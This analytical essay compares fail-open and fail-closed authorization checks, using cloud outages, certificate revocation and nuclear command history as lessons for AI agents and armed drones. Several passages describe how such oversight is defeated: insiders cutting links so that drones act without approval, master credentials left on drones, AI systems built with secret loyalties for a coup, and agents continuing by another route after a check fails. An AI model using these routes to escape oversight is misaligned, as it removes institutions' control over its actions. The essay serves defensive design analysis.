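A faulty check can accidentally stop a large company's services, as happened in the Google Cloud outage of June 12, 2025. The outage began in Service Control, the system that checks outside programs' requests. According to Google's incident report, engineers had added a new quota check two weeks earlier without proper error handling, and Service Control crashed when a policy with blank fields reached the new code. The system failed closed, blocking legitimate customers, only because nobody had written a rule for what to do when the quota check failed.

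Google's stated remedy was to separate Service Control's functions and make them fail open. Failing open is sensible for quotas, but Service Control also checks whether a caller is authorized. If that check failed open, unauthorized callers might get into customers' systems. Separating the functions is therefore the more useful part of the remedy, because it lets Google choose a different default for each.

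A Microsoft outage in March 2021 was closer to a failed authorization check. Microsoft's Azure Active Directory service confirmed users' identities for its own products, such as Teams, and for many other companies' applications. The service issued signed tokens, and applications checked the signatures against a published list of keys. According to Microsoft's incident report, an automated cleanup on March 15 removed a key that engineers had marked to keep. As applications picked up the new list, they began rejecting genuine tokens signed with that key.

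Microsoft restored the list after about two hours. But applications had stored the faulty version and refreshed it at different times, so some users had trouble until the next morning, more than 14 hours after the outage began. Microsoft had already started to introduce a backup authentication system. It could issue tokens, but it didn't help because the failure was in checking them. An army could make the same mistake by building a second office to sign approvals while all its drones relied on one list of trusted keys.

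Microsoft's remedy was to add safeguards against removing a key by mistake. It did not propose that applications accept tokens they couldn't verify, since doing so would have let anyone in. Google's quota checks could fail open because ignoring a quota for a few hours does little damage. For identity checks, Microsoft had to accept the risk of stoppages and try to make them rarer and shorter.

Both outages ended within a day because the companies controlled the broken systems and could still reach them. A force whose drones had rejected a genuine key might have to send the correction over the same link the enemy was jamming. Until the correction arrived, the drones would keep rejecting valid approvals, and somebody might have to update them by hand after they landed.

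## What does carrying on without authorization cost?

A fail-open system keeps working when an enemy jams the link or crashes the verifier. But while the check is down, it also lets through actions nobody would have approved, and an attacker can choose when that happens.

### The case for letting actions through

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its permission requests. If the permission system broke down with 100 requests waiting, a fail-closed rule would block about 97 actions that users would have allowed, to stop three that they wouldn't. Some of the users' approvals may be mistakes, because people who see similar prompts all day get into the habit of clicking yes. Anthropic itself makes this point in arguing for fewer interruptions. But even if a fifth of the approvals were mistakes, more than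 three-quarters of the blocked actions would have been legitimate.

Delay can also be deadly. Suppose a cargo drone needs headquarters' approval to fly blood to a field hospital, and the link is down for two hours. Under a fail-closed rule, a patient may die waiting, while the worst likely result of an unapproved flight is a lost drone. The shootdown order of September 11, 2001, would likewise have come too late to stop United 93.

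Outages are also usually accidents, at least in peacetime, as they were at Google, Microsoft and the Daejeon data center. In an accidental outage, nobody is waiting to push through forged requests, so carrying on without authorization for a few hours may do little harm.

Soldiers whose drones were blocked from firing during an ambush would probably look for a way to disable the enforcement point permanently. They are more likely to leave a fail-open check switched on because it gets in their way less, and it can then catch mistakes whenever the link works.

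The argument about accidents weakens quickly in a war. If each of the six parts of the authorization chain is 99.9% reliable, accidents alone would put the chain out of action for about 52 hours a year. An enemy who jams it for just one hour a day would add 365 hours, so hostile action would cause about seven-eighths of the total outage.

### When a revocation server didn't answer

The main objection to fail-open systems is that they skip a check whenever it is unavailable, so an attacker can bypass the check by making it unavailable. Web browsers had this weakness for years.

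Browsers used to ask the company that issued a website's certificate whether it was still valid, as they did in the DigiNotar case. This check could reveal that a thief with a bank's stolen secret key was still using the bank's certificate after the issuer had revoked it. If no answer came, most browsers accepted the certificate anyway. Engineers call this soft-fail, another term for fail-open.

Adam Langley, a Google engineer, explained the reasons for soft-fail and its main flaw in ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012). Checks often failed without any attack. For example, the login page of a hotel's wireless network may need a secure connection while the network blocks all other traffic, including the query to the issuer. The issuer's server could also go down. A browser that required an answer would have stopped working in either case.

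But a thief impersonating the bank has to intercept the customer's connection, and can then usually block the query too. The browser gets no answer, accepts the stolen certificate and shows the customer a fake bank site. Langley compared soft-fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because it might work 99% of the time and still be worthless if it fails when it is needed.

Langley also considered attackers who cannot block the query so easily. An attacker who can intercept only some of the customer's traffic is probably a large network operator, and could redirect the query by other means. The check can be effective against an attacker close to the bank's server, but that attacker can get new certificates from other issuers when the first is revoked. The check also had drawbacks for everyone. A successful query took about 300 milliseconds at the median and nearly a second on average,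 and it let the issuer see which site the customer was visiting.

Insisting on an answer, a rule known as hard-fail, is also dangerous. *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific internet address registry APNIC, notes that it makes the issuer's server a target for denial of service. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, was handling about 340 billion queries a month at its peak in early 2025, according to Aas (2025) in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*. If every browser had used hard-fail, an attacker who knocked that service offline could have cut people off from a large part of the web without attacking any websites.

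Langley's verdict is too harsh for some other systems. Anyone impersonating a bank needs a position on the network where they can easily block the query, but a criminal who steals a supplier's password and sends the finance ministry a false invoice may have no way to take down the ministry's gateway. A fail-open gateway would still catch that criminal, but not one who could also take it down.

### How browsers handle revocation now

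Browser makers have moved away from live queries. Chrome generally makes none, according to Chromium, the open-source project behind it. Google instead collects revocations and pushes a list to each copy of the browser, as Langley proposed in 2012. An attacker can defeat a live query by blocking it during the attack, but has to block every update from the moment of the revocation to defeat a pushed list. That is much harder when the victim carries a laptop between home, office and café.

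Chrome's list is mainly for emergencies, and *CRLite* (2025) estimates that it includes about 35,000 of four million revocations, or 1%. Mozilla's Firefox stores a compressed list of every revoked certificate that appears in the public certificate logs. It updates the list every 12 hours and downloads about 300 kilobytes a day. Mozilla said it would drop live queries for the most basic kind of certificate starting with Firefox 142. Let's Encrypt shut down its service for answering live queries on August 6, 2025, mainly to protect users' privacy.

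Websites, like drones, can use short-lived credentials instead of relying on revocation. Since January 2026, Let's Encrypt has offered 160-hour certificates to any website, because revocation is unreliable (McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). If the issuer fails, a site that renews each certificate halfway through its life has at least 80 hours before its current one expires.

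Most sites have not gone that far. The default certificate lifetime is still 90 days, and industry rules will not cap lifetimes at 47 days until March 2029, according to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. APNIC doubts that such a reduction will help much, because attackers now do their damage in minutes.

A real incident tested the pushed lists in October 2026. A researcher found that eight signing keys belonging to the certificate company eMudhra were weak, and one of them was the number 4 (Pogorelec, *Ubuntu certificate revocation checks arrive in curl, OpenSSL is next*, 2026). Anyone with one of these keys could have created a certificate for any website. Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC on October 17 and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59 (Jackson, *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*). Chrome blocked them the same day. Neither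 browser needed a restart (Jackson; Google, *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates*, 2026). Apple's devices blocked them on October 19 and Microsoft's software on October 20 (*eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, 2026).

Most other software went on trusting the certificates until its suppliers shipped an update, Pogorelec reports. Jackson noted that programs needed no update if they reliably checked for revocation and refused to connect when the check got no answer, but few programs do this. Ubuntu, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, has since added a local list to curl, a common download tool. Until the first copy of the list arrives, curl behaves as it did before, so a new machine briefly fails open.

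Better revocation also gives issuers, and the governments with authority over them, more power over the websites that depend on their certificates. Foreign issuers have revoked about 11,000 certificates belonging to some 1,300 Russian sites since the summer of 2026, and the Japanese issuer GlobalSign was planning another mass revocation in November, according to CNews' *Chrome и Firefox перестанут открывать еще 11 тысяч российских сайтов. Лишают SSL-сертификатов* (2026). A browser that ignored revocations would still open those sites.

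An armed force could also push revocation lists, with headquarters broadcasting revoked credentials at regular intervals and each drone storing the latest list. Even Firefox's 300-kilobyte list, which covers the whole web, would take only about two minutes to send at 19.2 kilobits per second, the speed of Russia's Gonets satellites. To block a revocation, an enemy would then have to jam the drone from the moment it was issued instead of only at the moment of the strike. This is easier in a war, where jammers may run all day, than for a thief in a café. A list that arrives every 12 hours also can't call off a strike six minutes after its approval, and a revocation list can't supply an approval that the drone never received.

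### The insider who cuts the link

If an AI system defers to an institution only while connected to it, an official or officer who wants to escape that institution's oversight can do so by cutting the connection. An insider may only have to unplug a cable to block the authorization check, while an outsider needs a jammer or an intrusion.

Suppose the law requires an independent treasury office to approve the finance ministry's large payments, and the minister wants to pay an armed group that the office would never approve. If the ministry's gateway fails open, meaning it allows payments when it can't reach the office, the minister can order an hour of "network maintenance" on the connection. The payment agent then sends the money, and the log shows an outage. The minister hasn't forged an approval or attacked the software, and investigators would have trouble proving that the maintenance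 was a pretext.

The same trick would be more dangerous with weapons. A general might command 500 armed drones that take orders from a local console but must confirm each strike with the defense ministry. If the drones can strike without confirmation when the link is down, the general can escape the ministry's control at any time by switching off a relay.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why this could matter so much. People who seize power have always needed many others to help, such as soldiers to hold the streets and officials to run the ministries, and coups can fail when enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do the same work would remove this obstacle. The paper describes the risk that a leader could deploy systems loyal to the leader personally, that someone could build secret loyalties into them, or that a small group could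 get exclusive access to the most capable systems.

An authorization check could replace some of the protection that soldiers' refusals used to provide, because the drones would not act against parliament without approval from an institution outside the general's control. But if the check fails open, the drones would act whenever they could not reach that institution, so the general would only need control of the connection. The general would not need a secretly disloyal system or exclusive access to a powerful one.

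Failing closed also carries a risk, because plotters may want to stop the forces that would defend the government. If those forces' drones fail closed, plotters can ground them by cutting their link to the government. The Soviet plotters of August 1991 cut off their president's communications. The plotters' own drones would stop too if they needed the same approvals, and the outcome would then depend more on people, who can refuse orders. On Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument, that is better than having machines that obey whoever controls the console. It is less reassuring for a country that has replaced most of its soldiers with drones, because a few hundred armed plotters might be enough to seize power once the drones are grounded.

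Neither default helps if the plotters control the authority source, since they can then issue valid approvals. An AI agent can also defeat a check without an insider's help. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents may continue by another route after a check fails.

### Comparing the defaults in numbers

In a hypothetical example, 100 actions are waiting when the authorization check goes down. Ninety-five are legitimate, and each is worth 1. The other five are illegitimate, and each would do harm *h*. A working check would have let through the 95 and stopped the five.

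If the system stops, it gives up the 95 legitimate actions, for a loss of 95. If it carries on, it lets through the five bad ones, which do 5*h* of harm. The two are equal when *h* = 95/5 = 19, so carrying on is better as long as a bad action does less than 19 times as much harm as a legitimate one does good.

That assumes the outage is an accident. If an attacker caused it and adds 20 bad actions once the check is down, carrying on lets through 25 bad actions. They do 25*h* of harm, so the break-even point falls to 95/25 = 3.8.

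| Harm from each bad action | Cost of stopping | Cost of carrying on, accident | Cost of carrying on, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95 | 10 | 50 |
| 10 | 95 | 50 | 250 |
| 50 | 95 | 250 | 1,250 |

If each bad action does a harm of 2, carrying on is the better choice whatever caused the outage, and at 50 stopping is better. Between 3.8 and 19, the right choice depends on the cause. The people affected often can't determine the cause in time, as Ukrainian soldiers found during the Starlink failure of July 2025.

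They may still be able to estimate the odds. If *p* is the probability that an outage is an attack, the expected number of bad actions is 5 + 20*p*, and the break-even harm is

$$h^* = \frac{95}{5 + 20p}$$

This falls by half, to 9.5, at *p* = 0.25. It falls to 4.2 at *p* = 0.875, the share that resulted from jamming for an hour a day.

### Why past error rates mislead

An owner would probably get the figure of five bad actions in 100 from records made while the check was working, when few attackers bother to submit forged requests because the check will refuse them. Once the check is down, 25 of the 120 waiting actions are bad, or 21%. Anthropic's 97% approval rate has the same limitation, since it describes what users approved while the permission system was running.

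Records of earlier outages can also make failing open look safer than it is. Suppose a ministry's gateway has failed open in ten accidental outages and the ministry lost no money. Those cases are little guide to an outage that a thief has planned, because thieves had no warning of the accidental ones and no time to prepare.

The choice of default also affects whether anyone attacks. Suppose blocking the check costs an attacker 60, and each bad action causes 10 in harm. A saboteur gains whatever the owner loses, and can block the check but cannot add bad actions. A thief can add 20 false payments and gains 10 from each, but gains nothing from a stoppage. A hostile state also gains whatever the owner loses and can add 20 bad actions.

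| Attacker | Gain if the system fails closed | Gain if the system fails open |
|---|---|---|
| Saboteur | 95: attacks | 50: doesn't attack |
| Thief | 0: doesn't attack | 200: attacks |
| Hostile state | 95: attacks | 250: attacks |

Failing closed deters the thief but attracts the saboteur, and failing open does the reverse. Neither deters the hostile state, though failing closed limits the damage to 95. A finance ministry that mostly worries about fraud should therefore fail closed, unless it expects blackmailers to freeze its payments. An armed force has to plan for an enemy who can exploit either policy, which favors failing closed when a bad action does more than 3.8 times as much harm as a delay.

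Keeping the default secret would help only briefly, because anyone who causes a short outage, or watches an accidental one, can see whether the drones stop.

The benefit of failing closed is also hard to see. The ministry will have records of every payment delayed by an accidental outage, but not of the thefts that the rule deterred. After a few years without attempted thefts, managers may decide that the rule does more harm than good and switch it off. Thieves would then have more reason to try, so those years would no longer be a good guide to the risk.

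### What the example leaves out

The attacker may add far more than 20 bad actions, because software can produce forged requests quickly. With 200 forged requests, the break-even harm falls to 95/205, or about 0.46. Carrying on would then be the worse choice even if each bad action did only half as much harm as a legitimate one did good.

The loss from stopping may also be less than 95, because many delayed actions can go ahead later. If nine in ten legitimate actions lose no value when delayed, the loss is 9.5. The break-even harm is then 1.9 in an accident and 0.38 in the attack with 20 added actions.

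The example assumes that every bad action is equally harmful, so it does not show how much worse a single strike that starts a war would be than 25 small frauds. An average is a poor guide when one mistake could outweigh everything else the system does.

The biggest omission favors carrying on instead. For some actions the delay is itself fatal, as when a ship's defenses wait for approval while a missile approaches. Suppose one of the 95 legitimate actions is this urgent and worth 500. Stopping then loses 594, and the break-even harm rises to about 119 in an accident and 24 in an attack. One urgent action can therefore change the answer for the whole queue from stopping to carrying on, which is one reason armed forces sometimes pre-delegate their most urgent decisions.

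## How have nuclear forces handled a lost chain of command?

Nuclear planners have faced the choice between stopping and carrying on since the 1950s. They want a weapon that always works when someone with authority orders its use, and never works otherwise. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, an essay by Feaver and Geers on nuclear and cyber weapons, calls this the always/never dilemma. The essay adds a third demand, for stricter civilian control than other weapons need, and notes that measures serving one demand often weaken another.

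The conflict is manageable while the command link works, because the weapon can stay locked until it receives a valid order. It becomes acute if an enemy kills the president or cuts the link. A weapon that stays locked may then never work, but letting it unlock without an order means it may go off without lawful authority. This gives the enemy a reason to strike the leadership first, since killing a few dozen people might disable thousands of warheads.

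The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union prepared for a lost chain of command in different ways. None of their arrangements has been tested in a nuclear war, so the evidence comes from declassified documents, insiders' accounts and a few occasions when command links failed for other reasons.

### Locks that need a code

In December 1960, members of the US Congress's atomic energy committee toured NATO bases where allied aircraft stood ready with American nuclear bombs. On one runway, a foreign pilot sat in a loaded plane, and the only visible American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist with the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

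President Kennedy ordered a better safeguard on June 6, 1962. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying "permissive links," which engineers call permissive action links (PALs), for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would deliver them.

A permissive action link (PAL) keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The simplest were mechanical combination locks, some of which blocked the space where a vital part had to go. The first electromechanical PALs took a four-digit code, and later ones took six or twelve digits. One six-digit type accepted six different codes, so a single message could unlock one group of weapons and leave the others locked.

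A limit on wrong guesses matters as much as the length of the code. If a lock allows ten guesses, a thief has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening a four-digit lock with one valid code. With the same limit, the chance for a six-digit lock with six valid codes is about 1 in 17,000.

Designers also had to stop thieves from wiring around the lock, so they buried it deep inside the warhead. On later models, tampering or too many wrong codes disables the weapon, which must then go back to the factory. This keeps a thief from using the weapon, but it also lets a saboteur disable it by entering wrong codes on purpose. An AI authorization system that locks a drone after several bad credentials would have the same weakness, and an enemy might be able to send the bad credentials by radio.

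The locks took years to reach every weapon. *History of the Mk 49 Warhead*, by Sandia National Laboratories, which engineered the locks, dates the refitting of Jupiter missile warheads to September 29, 1962, about two weeks before the Cuban missile crisis. Other accounts say the Jupiters in Turkey still had no locks during the crisis, so the work may only have started in September. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the US commander there to destroy the missiles if anyone tried to launch them without Kennedy's permission. In 1974, when two NATO members clashed, the US defense secretary learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons still had no locks.

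The Navy had a different objection. According to the National Security Archive (2022), which published a history by the Sandia engineer William Stevens, the Navy's commanders at sea used to hold a removable part of each weapon until they decided to fire. Doing this with submarine missiles would have slowed a launch unacceptably. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) explains that submarine crews remained technically able to launch without contact with command until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting a coded control device to all the missiles.

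### Eight zeros

Many commanders disliked the locks, and contributors to a cryptography mailing list discussed why in *When your security is too secure*. One argued that availability came before everything else in a system meant to guarantee retaliation. Another thought the resistance was largely political, because senior generals thought Kennedy's order meant he distrusted them, although his main worry was weapons on foreign soil. Blair (2014), reviewing a history of nuclear accidents, agreed with its author that the perceived need for usable weapons had overridden safety concerns.

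Bruce Blair, who had served in an underground launch center for Minuteman missiles, said that until 1977 the code that unlocked the missiles was 00000000, and that every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that crews had never used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. In reply, Blair (2015) reproduced a 1973 technical manual that gives eight zeros as the panel's normal setting. The launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. The manual makes the Air Force's denial very hard to believe.

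Crews got a real code because of a staffing problem. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, wanted fewer crews working more shifts, so it wanted to let one of the two officers on duty sleep. That weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other. Blair, quoting SAC's own history for 1977, writes that SAC compensated by removing the code from the launch centers and sending it with the launch order.

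For 15 years, then, the Minuteman force had a lock that was designed to fail closed but was open in practice. Officers in the field could easily defeat an AI authorization system in the same way, for example by leaving a master credential on every drone in case the link failed. An inspector who looked only at the hardware would still find a working check. But using a real code had a drawback, because crews could no longer launch unless someone outside survived to send it.

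### Authority handed down in advance

Before the first permissive action link (PAL) existed, President Eisenhower addressed the risk of a lost chain of command by authorizing some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle describes speed as the main reason for this pre-delegation, because the United States in the 1950s had almost no early warning of an attack and no efficient way to send a president's order to the forces. Feaver and Geers put more weight on preventing an enemy from paralyzing retaliation by killing the leadership or cutting its communications.

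In April 1956, Eisenhower gave air defense forces advance authority to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. He approved broader instructions for top commanders in 1959. Outsiders had no documentary proof of this until 1998, when the National Security Archive published *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority*. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) later made the instructions themselves available.

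The instructions covered major attacks on the United States or on large US forces abroad. A commander could act only if there was no time or no way to reach the president, and the authority ended as soon as contact returned. Eisenhower tightened the wording himself so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that nobody else had seen them. But Burr points out that the text didn't distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces overseas, so the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war if Soviet tanks had overrun US troops in West Germany.

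SAC also had a test that combined two kinds of evidence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* covers a case in which a nuclear attack on the United States "has in fact occurred", officers have confirmed it by procedures the president approved, and nobody can reach the Joint Chiefs. Censors have removed what SAC could then do, but the surviving text treats the attack and the loss of contact as separate conditions, whereas an ordinary fail-open rule permits action on loss of contact alone.

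Feaver and Geers compare pre-delegation with two alternatives. The constitutional line of succession passes power from the president to the vice president, the Speaker of the House and so on, but this may be too slow if many of them are dead or missing. Authority could instead pass down the military chain, but as links fail and recover, several people might each believe they are in charge. Pre-delegation avoids some of this confusion and costs almost nothing compared with a communications network that could survive any attack.

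However, letting commanders act alone is hard to combine with code locks. A commander who may have to act alone needs every code that a valid order requires, and so can make an unauthorized order look genuine to everyone below. The safeguard is the commander's integrity, and General Curtis LeMay, then head of SAC, gave reason for concern about it in 1957. He told a presidential commission that he would destroy Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack, although Eisenhower's instructions allowed commanders only to respond to attacks.

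President Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned in January 1961 that, under existing instructions, a subordinate commander who faced a large Russian military action and couldn't reach the president could start a nuclear war. Kennedy left those instructions in place. Standing orders code-named Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even if China had no part in the attack. In October 1968, President Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing the orders, and he ordered commanders to answer a conventional attack only with conventional forces.

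Knight-Boyle finds that the last formal authority of this kind, for low-yield weapons in air defense, apparently ended in 1992, but Feaver and Geers say that nobody outside the government knows whether any remains. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually concluded that its risks outweighed its benefits. Better warning systems and communications also made the authority easier to give up.

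### Britain's sealed letters

Only the prime minister can authorize a British nuclear launch. In a crisis, the prime minister can name deputies who would decide if the prime minister died. Each of the four missile submarines also carries a letter in which the prime minister tells the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government and its communications.

In *United Kingdom* (2019), John Gower, a retired rear admiral who commanded submarines and later handled nuclear policy at the defense ministry, explains how these letters of last resort work. A captain who suspects that Britain has been destroyed must complete a long, multi-stage process before opening the letter. Enemies don't know what it says, so they have to allow for retaliation even if the prime minister has ruled it out.

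British submarine missiles have no permissive action links (PALs), because a lock that needed a code from London would defeat the purpose of the prime minister's letter of last resort, which tells the captain what to do if the government has been destroyed. The submarine sails with everything it needs to launch, so it relies on procedure to prevent misuse. When a normal firing order arrives, two officers other than the captain authenticate it and decode it with separate sets of codes.

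The submarine also avoids transmitting because a signal could reveal its position, so the command system cannot depend on a reply. A drone that must regularly ask headquarters for a new credential could reveal its position each time it asks. It could stay better hidden if headquarters broadcast credentials that the drone only had to receive.

A submarine captain who hears nothing has the same difficulty as the drone, because silence could mean either a destroyed capital or a broken transmitter. But the captain usually has time to investigate. In peacetime the missiles are at several days' notice to fire, and the submarine is very hard to find, so there is little pressure to launch the missiles before an enemy destroys them.

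The public doesn't know what British prime ministers have written in their letters to submarine captains. Forces News lists the believed options as retaliating, not retaliating, leaving it to the captain's judgment, or placing the submarine under American or Australian command. A 2016 Guardian report gave a slightly different list. *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains* (tompashby, 2026) reports that in July 2026, after Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer, the defense ministry said it held no information on the options. The government doesn't keep old letters, so historians cannot check whether the instructions were clear. A force that gave its AI systems sealed instructions would need to keep copies to establish afterward what it had authorized.

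### How automatic was Perimeter?

The Soviet Union gave machines a larger role. On November 13, 1984, US intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles that took off 40 minutes apart. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) identified the launches, which had looked like a routine test, as an exercise of a secret system for retaliating after the leadership was dead. The system's designers wanted to prevent a sudden strike from paralyzing the arsenal, which was also why the United States pre-delegated authority.

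The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand. *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student history essay by Beudot, describes how it worked when it entered service in 1985. Sensors were meant to detect the tremors, flashes and air pressure of nuclear explosions. If an attack had wiped out the leadership, Perimeter would launch command missiles that would fly over the country and radio launch codes to the surviving missiles in their silos. To block the launch order, an enemy would have had to stop the command missiles as well as cut every cable and destroy every radio station.

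There is good evidence that the Soviet Union had command missiles and tested them. Sources disagree about whether a person or a machine would have decided to launch them. Blair wrote in 1993 that the system could launch thousands of warheads automatically. RAND likewise describes an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders, and analyzes one path to accidental nuclear war in which Perimeter falsely indicates an attack.

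But a launch without national leaders can still involve people. Beudot mentions three duty officers in a bunker. Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on the system, said that the leadership had to switch it on during a crisis, that it then checked for both explosions and a loss of contact with the General Staff, and that officers in the bunker took the final step. He also said that designers considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. His account is more detailed than the claim of full automation and comes from someone who knew the system, but it doesn't establish how much freedom the officers had to refuse. If their orders were to launch whenever the conditions were met, their presence mainly protected against faulty equipment.

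Yarynich also defended Perimeter as a way to prevent war by mistake. A leader who received an uncertain warning of attack could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning was true. Without it, the leader might feel forced to launch within minutes. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on Perimeter's sensors and communications being more reliable than the original warning.

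| Arrangement | Main barrier to an unauthorized launch | If the leadership is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman missiles after 1977 | The crew doesn't have the code | The missiles stay locked unless someone else can send it |
| US pre-delegation | The integrity of a few commanders | A commander may act after a major attack |
| British letters | Procedures aboard the submarine | The captain opens the letter |
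| Perimeter, on Yarynich's account | Sensors, prior activation and duty officers | Command missiles send the launch codes |

### Silence from the warning sites, November 1961

At about 5 a.m. on November 24, 1961, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) headquarters in Nebraska lost contact with the missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland and with the air defense command NORAD. A Soviet attack might well have begun by destroying both. SAC told bomber crews to prepare for takeoff while it tried to find out what had happened.

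The alert lasted four minutes and no bomber took off, according to the press report *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U.S. Bombers to Runways*. SAC used short-wave radio to establish that there had been no attack. Four minutes was a large part of the time available, because planners expected the radars to provide at least 15 minutes' warning, according to Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*.

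The fault was at one microwave relay near Colorado Springs, which carried links that officers had thought could not all fail together. Disaster-Wise's *Defcon Diaries* (2014) attributes the fault to a telephone technician's error, while other accounts mention an overheated motor.

A shared relay can make spare lines almost worthless. Suppose each of two lines has a chance *p* of failing on a given day, and both run through a relay with a chance *s* of failing. The chance of losing both lines is

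$$P = s + (1-s)p^2$$

If each of the two lines fails on 1% of days and they fail independently, both fail on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If they share a relay that fails on 0.5% of days, both fail about twice a year, and a third line through the same relay would hardly help. Officers who don't know about the relay will wrongly think an accidental loss of both lines is extremely unlikely, so an attack will seem to be the better explanation.

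### A president cut off by his own ministers, August 1991

On August 18, 1991, plotters against the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, cut the telephone lines at his holiday home in Crimea. The officers who carried his nuclear briefcase, which he would use to authorize a launch, also lost contact. The defense minister, Dmitry Yazov, who was one of the plotters, had a second briefcase, and the chief of the General Staff had a third.

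The coup collapsed on August 21, and there is no sign that anyone tried to order a launch. Analysts disagree about whether the plotters could have done so without Gorbachev. The briefcases conveyed permission, but the General Staff controlled much of the machinery that would have sent the launch codes. The most reliable safeguard may have been an agreement among the heads of the air force, the navy and the missile forces, who reportedly decided to ignore any nuclear order from the plotters.

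Gorbachev was alive, unhurt and still the lawful president while he was out of contact. A rule that treated his silence as proof of death would have been wrong and would have handed power to whoever had cut the lines. Perimeter's reported requirement for signs of nuclear explosions would have prevented that mistake.

### Fifty missiles out of contact, October 2010

On October 23, 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of the 450 the United States then had. The outage lasted about 45 minutes by some accounts and nearly an hour by others. During that time, the crews could not properly monitor the missiles or launch them in the usual way. The Air Force said it could still have launched them from an aircraft.

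Investigators traced the fault to a badly fitted circuit card in one launch center's computer. Five centers shared the network and took turns sending messages to the missiles. When one center lost its place in the sequence, its signals interfered with those of the others. Having five centers protected the squadron if one was destroyed, but not if one kept transmitting at the wrong time. Verifiers that share a network could fail in the same way, and an attacker who took over one might silence the rest without damaging them.

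The missiles stayed in their silos. This was a safe way to fail because the force also had submarines at sea and 400 other land-based missiles, but it would have been much less safe during an attack on the silos.

### How much of this applies to AI?

An armed force could copy the principle that lost contact alone should never authorize an attack. For example, before a drone loses contact, a commander could approve a strike on a particular missile launcher only if the drone detects the launcher being raised to fire. Jamming alone would not then release the weapon. This safeguard is weaker than the nuclear one because an enemy can jam a drone cheaply and might fake a launcher with plywood and a motor, whereas nobody would set off nuclear explosions in the Soviet Union just to trigger Perimeter.

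Nuclear forces also need far fewer approvals than a large drone force would. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A force of 2,000 drones that each request five approvals a day would need 10,000 a day. If two officers each spent two minutes authenticating every approval, the work would take about 670 hours a day, or more than 80 people on eight-hour shifts. A 45-minute outage would delay about 310 approvals, whereas the one at F.E. Warren delayed none because nobody had ordered a launch.

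Nuclear decisions are also highly centralized. One short message can carry a president's order and the unlock code to many missiles, and Eisenhower could have his deputy defense secretary personally brief the handful of commanders who held advance authority. A drone's approval, by contrast, may be limited to one vehicle and expire in ten minutes. Hundreds of junior officers might have to hold advance authority, and nobody could vet them as carefully as the head of Strategic Air Command was vetted.

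A nuclear force that can survive an attack often loses little by waiting. A submarine captain can spend hours determining whether London still exists, because the cities the missiles might hit will still be there. AI systems may have less time, since a drone's target may drive away and a ship's defenses may have 90 seconds to respond. Land-based nuclear missiles face time pressure more like the ship's, because an attack could destroy them in their silos. Submarines relieved some of that pressure by providing a reserve that could survive an attack, but few AI systems will have a comparable reserve.

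Most AI decisions, however, have lower stakes than the use of a nuclear weapon, and many can tolerate some errors. Feaver and Geers doubt that the always/never dilemma applies to cyber weapons as it does to nuclear ones, partly because the United States tolerates low-level cyberattacks all the time. Similarly, a ministry can accept an occasional wrong payment if it can recover the money, so its payment agent doesn't need protection as strict as a missile's. The ministry can set limits in advance on what the agent may do alone, which would make little sense for a weapon whose first mistake could kill a million people.

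An AI force would also learn faster than a nuclear force whether its check works. US Strategic Command estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry out every step needed to use a weapon. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, the command does not combine this estimate with the reliability of the weapons, so nobody knows the overall chance that an order would succeed. If each were 95%, the overall chance would be about 90%. Minuteman crews practice with simulated launches twice a year. An AI force with 10,000 approvals a day would have far more data, provided it also counted the requests that never reached headquarters.

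## What may a system do while it cannot check?

Designers can decide in advance which actions a drone may still take after it loses its link. For example, they can let it keep filming a road but block it from firing at vehicles there. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots, requires a degraded mode to have an explicit boundary, rather than just being normal operation with worse performance. A jammed drone that flies more cautiously but can still fire at anything does not meet this requirement.

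### Permissions for the armed drone

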